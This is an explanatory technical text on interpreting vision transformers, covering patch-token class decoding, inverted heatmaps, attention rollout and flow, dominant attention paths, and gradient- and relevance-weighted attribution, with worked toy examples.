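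Vilas and colleagues used photographs with outlined objects to compare tokens on the object with tokens on its surroundings. The object's tokens aligned with the class earlier and more strongly, but in deep layers the surrounding tokens also aligned strongly with it. A heatmap from a deep layer can therefore be bright outside the object.

Patch tokens in ViT-B/32 get their class information from one another rather than from the class token. Setting all attention weights between different patch tokens to zero lowered the identifiability rate from 60.73% to 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Blocking attention between the patch tokens and the class token left the rate unchanged.

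The surrounding tokens get only part of their class information from the object. When the researchers removed the object's tokens at the input, the correct class ranked first in 38.68% of the surrounding tokens, down from 56.24% but still far above chance. This is probably because the model has learned which surroundings go with which class, though the remaining tokens keep their position vectors, so the gap may also reveal the object's rough outline. When the researchers removed the surroundings instead, the share for the object's tokens fell from 71.91% to 44.70%.

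The MLPs pushed tokens towards the correct class most often in the layers just before the last. Attention made weaker changes to more tokens, starting in earlier layers. In most models, the MLP with the most influence on the tokens' top-ranked class was in or near the second-to-last layer. The exception was a model that classifies from the average of its patch tokens, where the last MLP had the most influence. This fits the architecture, since the last MLP's changes to patch tokens affect the prediction only if the model averages those tokens.

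Vilas and colleagues also argue that their approach identifies relevant patches better than probes do. They trained a separate probe classifier for each token position and layer of ViT-B/32, with ten examples per class. In some inner layers, the probes recovered the class more accurately than the model's own classifier. But when the researchers removed tokens in order of probe score, the scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's accuracy.

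The researchers' own maps did better in this test, and removing up to 60% of the lowest-ranked tokens maintained or improved accuracy. To make these maps, they decoded the class token after each attention step and calculated how much the chosen class would have strengthened with more attention to each patch, instead of simply decoding the patches. The comparison therefore shows that an accurate probe can be a poor guide to what the model relies on, but not that patch-decoding scores are a good guide.

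### Which concepts appear at which depth

Early layers score poorly in class decoding, which could mean that they contain little of use or that they represent something other than classes. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) support the second explanation in *From Colors to Classes*. They labelled the 768 output neurons of every MLP in four 12-layer ViTs: DINOv2, MAE, CLIP (trained to match images with captions) and one trained on labels.

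The labelling works as follows:

1. Run about 113,000 images through the ViT and record how strongly each neuron responds.
2. Use CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image.
3. Give each neuron the word that best fits the images it responds to most strongly.
4. Keep only neurons whose match is better than the average for their layer.

Colours were the largest category in the first layer, where 19 neurons in the model trained on labels had the label "green". Textures and materials were common in early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated late ones. The number of different words was below 100 in early layers and roughly doubled by the late layers. ResNet50, a convolutional network, showed a similar order. That order is unsurprising in a convolutional network because its early layers can only combine neighbouring pixels, whereas a ViT can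 combine distant parts of the image from the first layer.

The training method made some difference. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images, almost half of the labelled neurons in the middle layers had texture labels. In CLIP, an unusually large share of the labelled neurons in late layers had labels for activities, such as fishing.

The broad order seems reliable because all four models share it, but the counts are less certain. Keeping only neurons above their own layer's average leaves roughly 310 to 330 in every layer, so the counts can't show whether some layers have more neurons with a clear meaning than others. The researchers also sorted the words into categories using chatbots and their own judgement. A label describes the images that activate a neuron, so a "green" neuron may have no effect on the predicted class.

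### Accurate models whose maps highlight the background

Many users of patch decoding expect the tokens on an elephant to have the highest elephant logits. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this on dozens of trained models. For an image $I$ whose object covers the set of patches $M$, they averaged the decoded score $S$ of the correct class over the object and over the background:

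$$S_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} S_i, \qquad S_{\text{bg}} = \frac{1}{|M^c|}\sum_{i \notin M} S_i$$

For a classifier, $S_i$ is the logit of the correct class at patch $i$. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so they used the cosine similarity between the projected patch token and the text "a photo of a …" with the class name filled in. The share $A$ is the fraction of images in which the object scores higher:

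$$A = \frac{\text{number of images with } S_{\text{obj}} > S_{\text{bg}}}{\text{number of images}}$$

They call a model *aligned* if $A$ is at least 66.7%, *inverted* if it is below 33.3%, and "unexplainable" in between. The images came from PartImageNet++, a dataset with outlined objects. For most models they decoded the second-to-last layer, because training does not directly optimize patch tokens that the classifier never receives.

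| Model | Accuracy | $A$, second-to-last layer | $A$, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 92.4% | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.6% | 92.2% | 95.1% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 90.6% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CLIP-B/16 | – | 2.0% | 14.3% |

DeiT-S/16, a smaller ViT trained only on ImageNet, is almost as accurate as ViT-B/16, but in 98.6% of images the background scores at least as high as the object. The two ViT-B/16 models share an architecture, but one was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that favours weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, four were inverted and two fell in between. Every model trained on images and captions was inverted, including one that Schaffer and colleagues trained with a different loss to check whether CLIP's usual loss caused the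 inversion.

An intermediate $A$ can come from classes with opposite patterns. DINOv2-L/14 had an $A$ of 63.5% in its last layer, where the object scored higher for most non-animal classes but not clearly higher or lower for animals. One layer earlier, the object scored lower for animals.

Background tokens with large norms do not explain the inversion. When the researchers replaced the logit with cosine similarity, which ignores the norm, $A$ for DeiT-S/16 fell only from 1.4% to 1.3%. Adding registers also did not determine whether a model was aligned.

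These checks don't address another weakness of the score. $S$ is the logit of a single class, while a prediction depends on the differences between logits. If all 1,000 logits are lower on the object than on the background, an object token can rank the correct class first and still look dark on the map. The ranks that Vilas and colleagues used avoid this problem. Some of the inversion in real classifiers might therefore disappear with a different score, but the next result shows that inversion can remain.

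### One optimal rule, opposite maps

Schaffer and colleagues proved that the same toy transformer can make identical, optimal predictions with an aligned or an inverted map. An "image" in their proof is a row of $N$ numbers, one of which is the object and the rest random background. Each class has its own bell-shaped distribution for the object's value. Let $e_{i,n}$ be the evidence for class $i$ at position $n$, a positive number that is larger the better the value there fits class $i$ rather than background. Because the object could be anywhere, the best possible classifier adds up the evidence over all positions:

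$$\text{logit}_i = \log v_i + \beta_i, \qquad v_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} e_{i,n}$$

The constant $\beta_i$ accounts for how common the class is and how widely its values spread.

The toy model has a single attention step. Each patch token starts with its own evidence for every class, and the class token starts with zeros. All attention weights are equal, and the value matrix multiplies what it passes on by a constant, so every token receives $\alpha v_i$ for some number $\alpha$. The classifier divides by $\alpha$ before taking the logarithm. For the class token $\alpha$ cancels out, which leaves exactly the optimal logit. A patch token, however, still has its own evidence from the skip connection, and patch decoding gives

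$$S_n = \log\left(v_i + \frac{e_{i,n}}{\alpha}\right) + \beta_i$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, a patch's own evidence raises its score. If $\alpha$ is −1 or lower, the same evidence reduces it. Take three patches with evidence 8 for the correct class at the object and 1 at each background position, so that $v_i = 10$, and set $\beta_i = 0$:

| $\alpha$ | Class token's logit | Object's score | Background's score | Map |
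|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | log 18 = 2.89 | log 11 = 2.40 | Aligned |
| −1 | 2.30 | log 2 = 0.69 | log 9 = 2.20 | Inverted |
| 100 | 2.30 | log 10.08 = 2.31 | log 10.01 = 2.30 | Almost flat |

At $\alpha = -1$, each patch's score includes the evidence from every patch except itself, so only the object's token has a score that leaves out the object. This inversion remains when classes are compared. If the evidence for a second class is 1 at all three positions, that class scores log 2 at each of them. The background tokens then score higher for the correct class, while the object's token scores the two classes equally.

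If the class differs from the background, the theorem guarantees that the map is, on average, aligned for every positive $\alpha$ and inverted for every $\alpha$ of −1 or below. Single images can deviate because background noise sometimes resembles the object. As $\alpha$ becomes very large, positive or negative, the map becomes flat in every image. Real ViTs have no logarithm in their classifier, but the paper shows that a linear classifier gives the same three kinds of map and the same predicted classes, though no longer the exact probabilities.

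Training that depends only on the model's output cannot favour one value of $\alpha$ over another. The proof doesn't explain why DeiT-S/16 in particular is inverted, and it covers only a single layer with equal attention weights, which is far simpler than a real ViT. Schaffer and colleagues also experimented with small 12-layer ViTs, using images with a small object planted in random noise. Their results suggest that both the data and chance affect which kind of map a model gives. Classifiers tended towards aligned maps when the noise was much stronger than the object and towards inverted maps when it was much weaker. Yet in one set-up with paired data, three training runs that differed only in their random seed gave an aligned, an inverted and an unexplainable model.

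This makes patch decoding unreliable for checking whether a model relies on the background. In the toy model, the object determines the prediction for every $\alpha$, so the inverted map would wrongly suggest that the model relies on the background. An aligned map doesn't prove that a model does not rely on the background, since ViT-B/16's map stays aligned even in the last layer, where the patch tokens have no effect on the prediction.

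### Proposed repairs

Several groups had already noticed inverted maps in CLIP and treated them as a defect. As Schaffer and colleagues recount, the usual remedies change the final attention block or remove some features until the map matches the object. This can help outline objects in a photograph, but as an explanation it is circular, because it assumes that the patch tokens ought to align with the object. The corrected map also no longer describes the computation that produced the original prediction.

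The Tuned Lens, developed for language models, instead trains a small translation for each layer before applying the model's own classifier:

$$s_\ell^i = \mathrm{LN}(z_\ell^i B_\ell + d_\ell)\, W + b$$

The matrix $B_\ell$ and vector $d_\ell$ correct for the different forms that information takes at different depths. The method assumes that one correction suits all tokens in a layer. Because it involves training, it may also recover information that the model does not use, which is the main weakness of probes.

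Another limitation is that a class label captures very little of what a layer represents. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by turning internal values into pictures with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It starts from the Diffusion Lens, which feeds the residual stream of an intermediate layer to the generator. In a CLIP model with 48 layers, the pictures began to resemble the input at around layer 30. But for single attention heads, many of the pictures looked alike and had little to do with the input photograph.

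Their Diffusion Steering Lens isolates the contribution of one head or MLP. It runs the photograph and an image of random noise through the model, and records the component's output in each run, $x$ and $x^*$. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + 100\,(x - x^*)$$

The method inserts $x_{\text{new}}$ into the noise run and holds the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values from that run. Only the skip connections can then carry the change to the end of the network, where the generator turns the result into an image.

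To test the pictures, the researchers pasted a flower onto photographs and had another AI model pick out the heads whose pictures showed a flower. Ablating those heads moved the model's output back towards its output for the original photograph. The effect was larger than for randomly chosen heads and close to that for heads selected by directly measuring their effect. Separately, ablating heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the output more, but some had little effect, possibly because other heads compensated.

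These results come from one model and eight photographs. The method needs an image generator that already works with the model's output, and an ordinary ImageNet classifier has no such generator. It also assumes that amplifying a component's output a hundredfold preserves its meaning and that the generator adds nothing of its own. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that either assumption can fail. Because the method blocks every route through later heads and MLPs, it can miss a head that matters mainly because later layers process its output. It does not correct an inverted map, because it shows what a component contributes to the output as a whole, not what each patch token contains.

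## Tracing attention paths back to the image

Decoding a deep patch token shows which class it most supports, but not where in the image that information came from. To find the source, researchers follow the attention weights backwards, because attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. They can add up all the paths from an image patch to the class token or look for the single strongest path, and the two methods can identify different patches.

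### One layer's attention map

A raw attention map shows the class token's attention weights in one layer, from a single head or averaged over heads, arranged in the grid of image patches. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) drew such maps from the last-layer heads of DINO. The maps outlined objects, although DINO had trained without labels. Some early methods found objects just by applying a threshold to these maps, but *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) describes them as noisy.

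Each weight in such a map belongs to a token, which after several layers may hold information from many squares of the photograph besides its own. The map also depends on the layer chosen. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (Im, Kim and colleagues, 2026) plotted the class token's attention at all 12 layers of DeiT-Tiny, a small ViT. For a photograph of a polecat, the maps were noisy in the early layers, concentrated on the animal in the middle layers and shifted towards parts of the background in the last ones.

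A small example shows how a last-layer map can mislead. The model has two layers, one head and three tokens: the class token and two image patches, p1 and p2. Each row lists one token's attention weights over all three tokens.

| Layer and token | to CLS | to p1 | to p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, p1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1, p2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

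In layer 2, the class token gives p2 three times as much weight as p1, so a last-layer map would highlight p2. But in layer 1, p2's token gives 80% of its attention to p1, so some of the information the class token gets from p2 originally came from p1.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to take this mixing into account. They developed it for language models, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it for the attention maps in the original ViT paper. Rollout starts with $R_0 = I$ and updates it at each layer:

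$$R_\ell = 0.5\,(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}$$

Here $A_\ell$ holds the attention weights of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection. The factor 0.5 makes every row sum to 1 again. After the last layer, the class token's row of $R_L$ gives the share that rollout assigns to each input token.

In the example, the class token's row in layer 2 becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) once the skip connection is included. The three rows of layer 1 become (0.65, 0.25, 0.1), (0, 0.75, 0.25) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). Multiplying them gives

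$$0.6\,(0.65, 0.25, 0.1) + 0.1\,(0, 0.75, 0.25) + 0.3\,(0, 0.4, 0.6) = (0.39,\ 0.345,\ 0.265)$$

Rollout favours p1, whereas the last layer's attention favoured p2.

Each entry of the result is a sum over paths. Writing $\tilde{A}_\ell = 0.5\,(A_\ell + I)$, the entry for input token $j$ and final token $i$ is

$$R_L[i,j] = \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \tilde{A}_L[i,k_{L-1}] \cdots \tilde{A}_2[k_2,k_1]\,\tilde{A}_1[k_1,j]$$

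The sum runs over every sequence of tokens $k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}$ through which information could pass on the way from $j$ to $i$. A path's weight is the product of the weights along it. With two layers, each patch has three paths to the final class token:

| Token after layer 1 | Path from p1 | Path from p2 |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.150 | 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.060 |
| p1 | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 |
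| p2 | 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.120 | 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.180 |
| Total | 0.345 | 0.265 |

The remaining 0.39 goes to the class token's own starting value, which is the same for every image. Most heatmaps leave this share out. Im and colleagues rescale the other shares to sum to 1, which gives p1 57% and p2 43%.

Turning these shares into a picture can exaggerate the difference. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes a typical method, which arranges the class token's row in a 14 by 14 grid, interpolates it to 224 by 224 pixels, and rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. In the example, rescaling would make p1 fully bright and p2 fully dark. Real rollouts can also be quite flat. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) measured a variance of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ between patches in the rollouts of MAE. With 196 patches, the typical deviation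 is about a fifth of the average share, but the rescaled map would still run from black to white.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. The class token's raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had one of 0.71. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, as one would expect if mixing makes later maps unreliable. On a sentiment model, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and no method's correlation exceeded 0.14.

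### Which paths rollout favours

Rollout gives the skip connection and the attention step equal weight at every layer. In a 12-layer ViT, the paths with exactly $k$ attention steps therefore receive a fixed part of the total weight, whatever the photograph:

$$\frac{1}{2^{12}}\binom{12}{k}$$

Counting a token's attention to itself as a step, paths with a single attention step get 0.3% of the weight, and those with five to seven steps get 61%. This emphasis on longer paths comes from the formula rather than from the trained model. It may be misplaced, since Dong and colleagues found that long paths did little better than guessing on their toy tasks.

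For two layers, one can write the whole product out:

$$R_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(A_2A_1 + A_2 + A_1 + I)$$

Only the term $A_2A_1$ contains paths with two attention steps. In the example, it accounts for about half of p1's total, and without it p2 would lead p1 by 0.20 to 0.175. The term can also be negligible. *From Transformer to Biology* (2024) expanded the rollout of a two-layer transformer applied to the game Pac-Man and found that dropping the product term hardly changed the scores, so rollout in that model was nearly the sum of two raw attention maps.

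### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe. Information can split across several paths, but no connection can carry more than its capacity, and whatever enters an intermediate token must leave it. A patch's score is the maximum flow between it and the final class token. A single path can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

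For p1 in the example, 0.25 can pass through the class token, 0.1 through p1's own token and 0.3 through p2's, for a total of 0.65. For p2, the amounts are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.5. p1 therefore also scores higher under attention flow. The two scores add up to more than 1 because each calculation can use the network's full capacity, so they are not shares of a whole. In deeper networks, paths share connections, so adding up their capacities would give too high a total.

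Abnar and Zuidema found that flow spreads its scores over a set of important tokens, while rollout gives more focused maps. Flow's scores agreed slightly better with gradients than rollout's did on the verb task (0.61 against 0.54), and the two methods agreed about equally well with the effect of replacing words.

The main drawback of attention flow is the amount of computation it needs. According to Abnar and Zuidema, computation for a model with $L$ layers and $n$ tokens grows with $L n^2$ for rollout and $L^2 n^4$ for flow. For ViT-B/16, these expressions come to about 470,000 and 200 billion. Halving the side of the patches to 8 pixels would quadruple their number, so rollout would need about 16 times as much computation and flow about 250 times as much. Later methods, such as *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025), still build on maximum flow.

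### Extracting a dominant path

Rollout and flow give each patch a score, but they don't identify a path from the patch to the class token. A researcher can find one by searching for the path with the largest product of attention weights. Checking every path is impossible in practice, because even when the heads are averaged, each patch in ViT-B/16 has about $197^{11}$, or $10^{25}$, paths to the final class token. Dynamic programming avoids this by storing only the best path to each token at each layer.

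Let $M_\ell(i)$ be the weight of the best path from any image patch to token $i$ after layer $\ell$. At the start, $M_0$ is 1 for every image patch and 0 for the class token, which rules out paths that begin with the class token's fixed starting value. Each layer then needs one update:

$$M_\ell(i) = \max_j \; \tilde{A}_\ell[i,j]\; M_{\ell-1}(j)$$

The program also records which $j$ gave the maximum. After the last layer, it follows these records back from the class token to a patch. The number of operations grows with $Ln^2$.

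In the example, the best weights after layer 1 are 0.25 for the class token (from p1), 0.75 for p1 (from itself) and 0.6 for p2 (from itself). For the class token after layer 2, the candidates are

$$0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.075, \qquad 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$$

The strongest single path starts at p2, stays in p2's token through layer 1, and moves to the class token in layer 2. p1 has the larger total, but its weight is spread over two fairly strong paths and one weaker one, while most of p2's weight is on a single path.

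The skip connection makes such results likely. In every layer, rollout assigns at least half of each token's weight to the token itself and divides the rest among the other tokens. A path that stays in one place therefore loses much less weight than one that moves, and the best path will often stay at its starting patch, move once to the class token and remain there. The drawing then tends to leave out the indirect routes that rollout was designed to capture.

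A dominant path can also carry very little of a patch's rollout score. If all attention weights in a 12-layer ViT were equal, the best path from a patch would carry about 0.03% of that score. Trained attention is more concentrated, which raises the share by an amount that depends on the model and the photograph. If a drawing of the path omits the share, readers can't tell whether the path carries most of the score or almost none of it.

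The usual drawing places the layers side by side, with a dot for each token and thicker lines for larger weights. If the path is drawn over the photograph instead, a bend at a patch means that the path passes through the token at that position, but the model may not have used the pixels there.

### Cut-offs and attention heads

Drawing every connection would cover the picture in lines, so software often removes the small weights. It also has to combine each layer's heads by averaging them, taking the largest or smallest weight for each pair of tokens, or selecting one head. Both choices can change the result.

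To see the effect of the heads, suppose layer 2 of the example has two heads and layer 1 stays the same. The class token's weights are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in head a and (0, 0, 1) in head b, which average to the old row (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The cut-offs in the table apply to the connections after adding the skip connection, without rescaling the remaining ones.

| Choice | Total, p1 | Total, p2 | Strongest path, p1 | Strongest path, p2 |
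|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads averaged, nothing removed | 0.345 | 0.265 | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| Connections below 0.2 removed | 0.270 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| Connections below 0.3 removed | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.180 |
| Head a only | 0.365 | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.070 |
| Head b only | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Larger weight of the two heads | 0.347 | 0.256 | 0.153 | 0.167 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.3 gives p2 the larger total instead of p1, because it removes the connection from p1 to the class token in layer 1. Selecting head a puts p1 ahead on both measures, and selecting head b puts p2 ahead on both. The last row uses the largest weights for each token, rescaled to sum to 1 before the skip connection is added. Using the smallest weights instead would leave only p2, the same result as selecting head b.

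Software packages differ in these settings. An example in the library *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)* uses a gradient-weighted version of rollout, takes the largest weight over heads and discards the lowest 90% of weights. According to its documentation, Orobix's *vit explainability* averages over heads and discards the same 90% by default for ordinary rollout. Abnar and Zuidema's formula discards no weights, so two maps labelled "attention rollout" may come from different calculations.

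Averaging gives all heads equal weight, which *GMAR* (2025) criticises as a source of misleading maps. Heads differ widely. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) found a first-layer head in which every patch attended strongly to itself, and several lower-layer heads whose patterns were similar for every image. Including the first kind in the average has the same effect as strengthening the skip connection, while including the second adds a pattern that carries little information about the image. Selecting heads avoids these effects, but the map then depends on how the researcher chose them.

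### What the weights leave out

Abnar and Zuidema's rollout simplifies the attention step by treating the new tokens as the old tokens plus a weighted average of them, which is $(A + I)$ times the old tokens. This leaves out the value vectors and the output matrix, so a token with a value vector near zero can still get a large share of the attribution, and high-norm tokens can create bright spots on plain background.

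Attention weights are also never negative, so rollout counts a patch's weight as positive even when the patch sends information that lowers the zebra logit. Rollout leaves out the MLPs too, which can strengthen, rewrite or cancel what attention brought into a token. For these reasons, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention weights combine, not as a causal explanation. The paper applied rollout to models that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, and rollout's full rankings of the input variables agreed only weakly with those of a gradient-based method.

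Giving the skip connection equal weight is another assumption. Let $\alpha$ be the weight of the attention step and $1-\alpha$ that of the skip connection. In the example, p1 has the larger total only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.19. At $\alpha = 0.1$, p2's total is 0.075 and p1's is 0.070. Values that low are plausible for some layers, given the high norm ratios that Raghu and colleagues measured. But even a separate $\alpha$ for each layer would simplify, since the ratio differs between tokens.

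Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, shows how far these omissions can take rollout from the real model. The measure is the Dobrushin coefficient, which compares the two most different rows of a rollout matrix:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j \lvert R_{ij} - R_{kj}\rvert$$

The coefficient is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows have no overlap. For the patch tokens of the 24-layer DINOv2-L, the average rollout over 512 images had a coefficient of 0.0022. Averaging over images can only lower this number, but Rola's upper bound for individual images was also small, at 0.065 on average. According to rollout, every patch token at the end contains nearly the same mixture of the input. But the real patch tokens remain distinct enough to outline objects and estimate depth at each point of a photograph, so the cause must be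 in the parts that rollout omits or in the true weight of the skip connection.

Finally, rollout does not depend on the class. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, it gives the same map for both the zebra and elephant logits. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates how much each patch contributes to the class token, regardless of which logit is highest. The map can suggest where the class token's information came from, but it can't show whether the classifier used it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) also argues that rollout's simple assumptions often cause it to highlight irrelevant tokens.

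### Leaving out the early layers

In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) proposed starting the calculation halfway through the network as a remedy. They tested methods developed mostly for language models and found that these performed poorly on ViTs. They blamed the way the methods combined layers, and identified two problems.

One problem was noise from the early layers. Mehri and colleagues showed this with DecompX, which splits each token into contributions from the input tokens without rollout. Its maps were noisy when it started at the first layer and much better when it started later.

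The other problem was that if a method produces small numbers at each layer, their product over many layers can shrink to almost nothing. ALTI, a rollout-based method, worked well on a larger model, but on a ViT-B with 8-pixel patches its maps were almost entirely blank and it did worse than random scores. Ordinary rollout is less prone to this because each of its rows always sums to 1.

SkipPLUS replaces the multiplication with a sum and leaves out the first half of the layers. Let $f_\ell$ be the part of the network from layer $\ell$ onwards, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be any method that scores the tokens entering it. For a 12-layer ViT,

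$$\mathrm{SkipPLUS} = \sum_{\ell=7}^{12} \mathcal{A}(f_\ell,\, z_{\ell-1})$$

The PLUS version sums over all 12 layers. Mehri and colleagues compared both versions on three ViTs, two trained on ImageNet and one on bone X-rays. PLUS already improved the maps of the language-model methods, so part of the gain came from adding instead of multiplying. When they then dropped the early layers one at a time, the first and middle layers stood out as starting points. DecompX combined with SkipPLUS gave the best results overall.

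Im and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion while keeping the multiplication. They used DeiT-Tiny to select 60, 80 or 100 patches of a photograph, then had a much larger ViT classify the image from those patches alone. Rollout over layers 7 to 12 selected more useful patches than full rollout or last-layer attention. The best starting layer was also 7 for DeiT-Base, but 5 for DeiT-Small. Because a different model classified the image, the test shows which patches are informative, but not necessarily which ones DeiT-Tiny relied on.

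Both approaches trace attention only part of the way back to the image. They score tokens in the middle of the network and colour the squares at the same positions, as if no information had moved between positions before then. In the three-token example, leaving out layer 1 gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and puts p2 far ahead of p1, which is the error rollout was meant to correct. The better results on real ViTs suggest that early attention weights add more noise than useful information about where a token's content came from, but they don't show that early layers leave the content in place.

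### Architectures without class-token attention

Rollout requires a table of attention weights between the same set of tokens at every layer, and usually a class token whose row becomes the map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ViT variants and could apply rollout to only one, the standard ViT-B/16.

Hierarchical models such as Swin restrict attention to windows that shift between layers, and they merge patches as the network gets deeper, so their attention tables don't match from one stage to the next. MaxViT combines attention within blocks with attention across a sparse grid. MobileViT combines attention with convolutions, which move information between positions without attention weights. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which does not compute the table of softmax weights.

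A missing class token is easier to work around if the rest of the architecture is standard. When a ViT classifies from the average of its patch tokens, one can average all the rows of $R_L$ instead of reading a single row. The resulting score gives each input token's share in the average output token, under the same assumptions about values, MLPs and skip connections. Biccari and colleagues use this kind of score for their age-prediction models, which also average their tokens before the final prediction.

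## Adding content and class to the traced paths

Attention rollout produces the same map for every class and ignores the vectors that the attention weights multiply. Later methods add this information through gradients, token lengths or shares of the class score. These methods can rank the same image patches very differently.

### Four rankings of the same patches

Suppose a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant, and that in the last layer the class token attends to four image patches through a single head. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the layer normalisation and MLP that follow. Let $u_j = v_j W_O$ be the vector that patch $j$ would add at full attention weight, and let $g$ be the gradient of the zebra logit $y$ with respect to the attention step's output, here a vector of length 1. The zebra logit then responds to an attention weight as follows:

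$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{0j}} = u_j \cdot g$$

| Patch | Attention weight | Length of $u_j$ | Gradient | Weight × length | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Zebra's flank | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Zebra's mane | 0.02 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Elephant's trunk | 0.13 | 6 | −3 | 0.78 | −0.39 |

The sky ranks first by attention alone, although its value vector is close to zero. The mane ranks first by gradient, the trunk by weight times length, and the flank by weight times gradient. The last column sums to 0.24, exactly what this attention step adds to the zebra logit.

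Even the last column doesn't show what would happen without a patch. If the class token could not attend to the sky, the softmax would spread that 60% over the other three patches in proportion to their weights. The step would then add 0.525 to the zebra logit instead of 0.24, an increase of 0.285, even though the sky's own contribution is positive (0.03).

### Weighting attention by gradient and relevance

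In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf keep rollout's multiplication across layers but replace the attention weights with class-specific scores:

$$\bar{A}_\ell = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A_\ell^h \odot R_\ell^h\right)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}_L \cdots \bar{A}_2\,\bar{A}_1$$

Here $\nabla A_\ell^h$ holds the gradients of the class score with respect to the attention weights, and $R_\ell^h$ holds the relevance of each weight. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two tables, and the plus sign means that negative results are set to zero. The class token's row of $C$ becomes the heatmap.

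The relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a relevance of 1 on the chosen class and passes it backwards, giving each input a share in proportion to its contribution. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

Skip connections and matrix products both cause problems for LRP. If a skip connection carries 101 and the step it bypasses adds −100, the result is 1, and LRP splits a relevance of 1 proportionally into 101 and −100. These shares still sum to 1, but such large numbers soon make the calculation unstable. In a product of two numbers, each factor alone accounts for the whole result, so each receives the full relevance and the total doubles.

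Chefer and colleagues rescale the two branches by the absolute size of their relevance. In the skip-connection example, the shares become 101/201 and 100/201, or about 0.50 each. This restores the total and keeps the numbers small, but it makes a negative branch positive.

Multiplying relevance by the gradient can also hide the sign. If an attention weight's relevance were simply its contribution to the logit, the product would be the weight times the *squared* gradient. The trunk would then score 0.13 × 9 = 1.17, more than the flank's 1.00, even though the trunk lowers the zebra logit. The published rules are more complicated, so this need not happen in practice. But Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, similarly criticize the method for approximating a squared relevance.

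A later version by Chefer and colleagues, often called GAE, drops the relevance and multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. For our four patches, this gives the last column of the table, with the trunk set to zero. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes how this version extended the approach to models that combine images and text.

On photographs with two objects, the original method gave a different map for each object's class, while rollout and ordinary LRP gave nearly the same map for both. The method conserves relevance while propagating it backward through the network, but then multiplies it by gradients and discards the negative results, so the values in the final map don't add up to the class score.

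### Using the gradient alone

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, leave out the attention weight and use only the gradient. At each layer they average all tokens and apply the classifier to the average, which gives a class score $s_\ell$ for that layer. They then compute

$$E_\ell(j) = \frac{1}{H(n+1)}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial s_\ell}{\partial A^h_{\ell,ij}}\right)^+$$

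where $n$ is the number of image patches. Averaging $E_\ell$ over the layers gives the final map. Rollout counts the attention between two patch tokens only if a path leads on from there to the class token. LeGrad has no such requirement, because it scores the average of all tokens.

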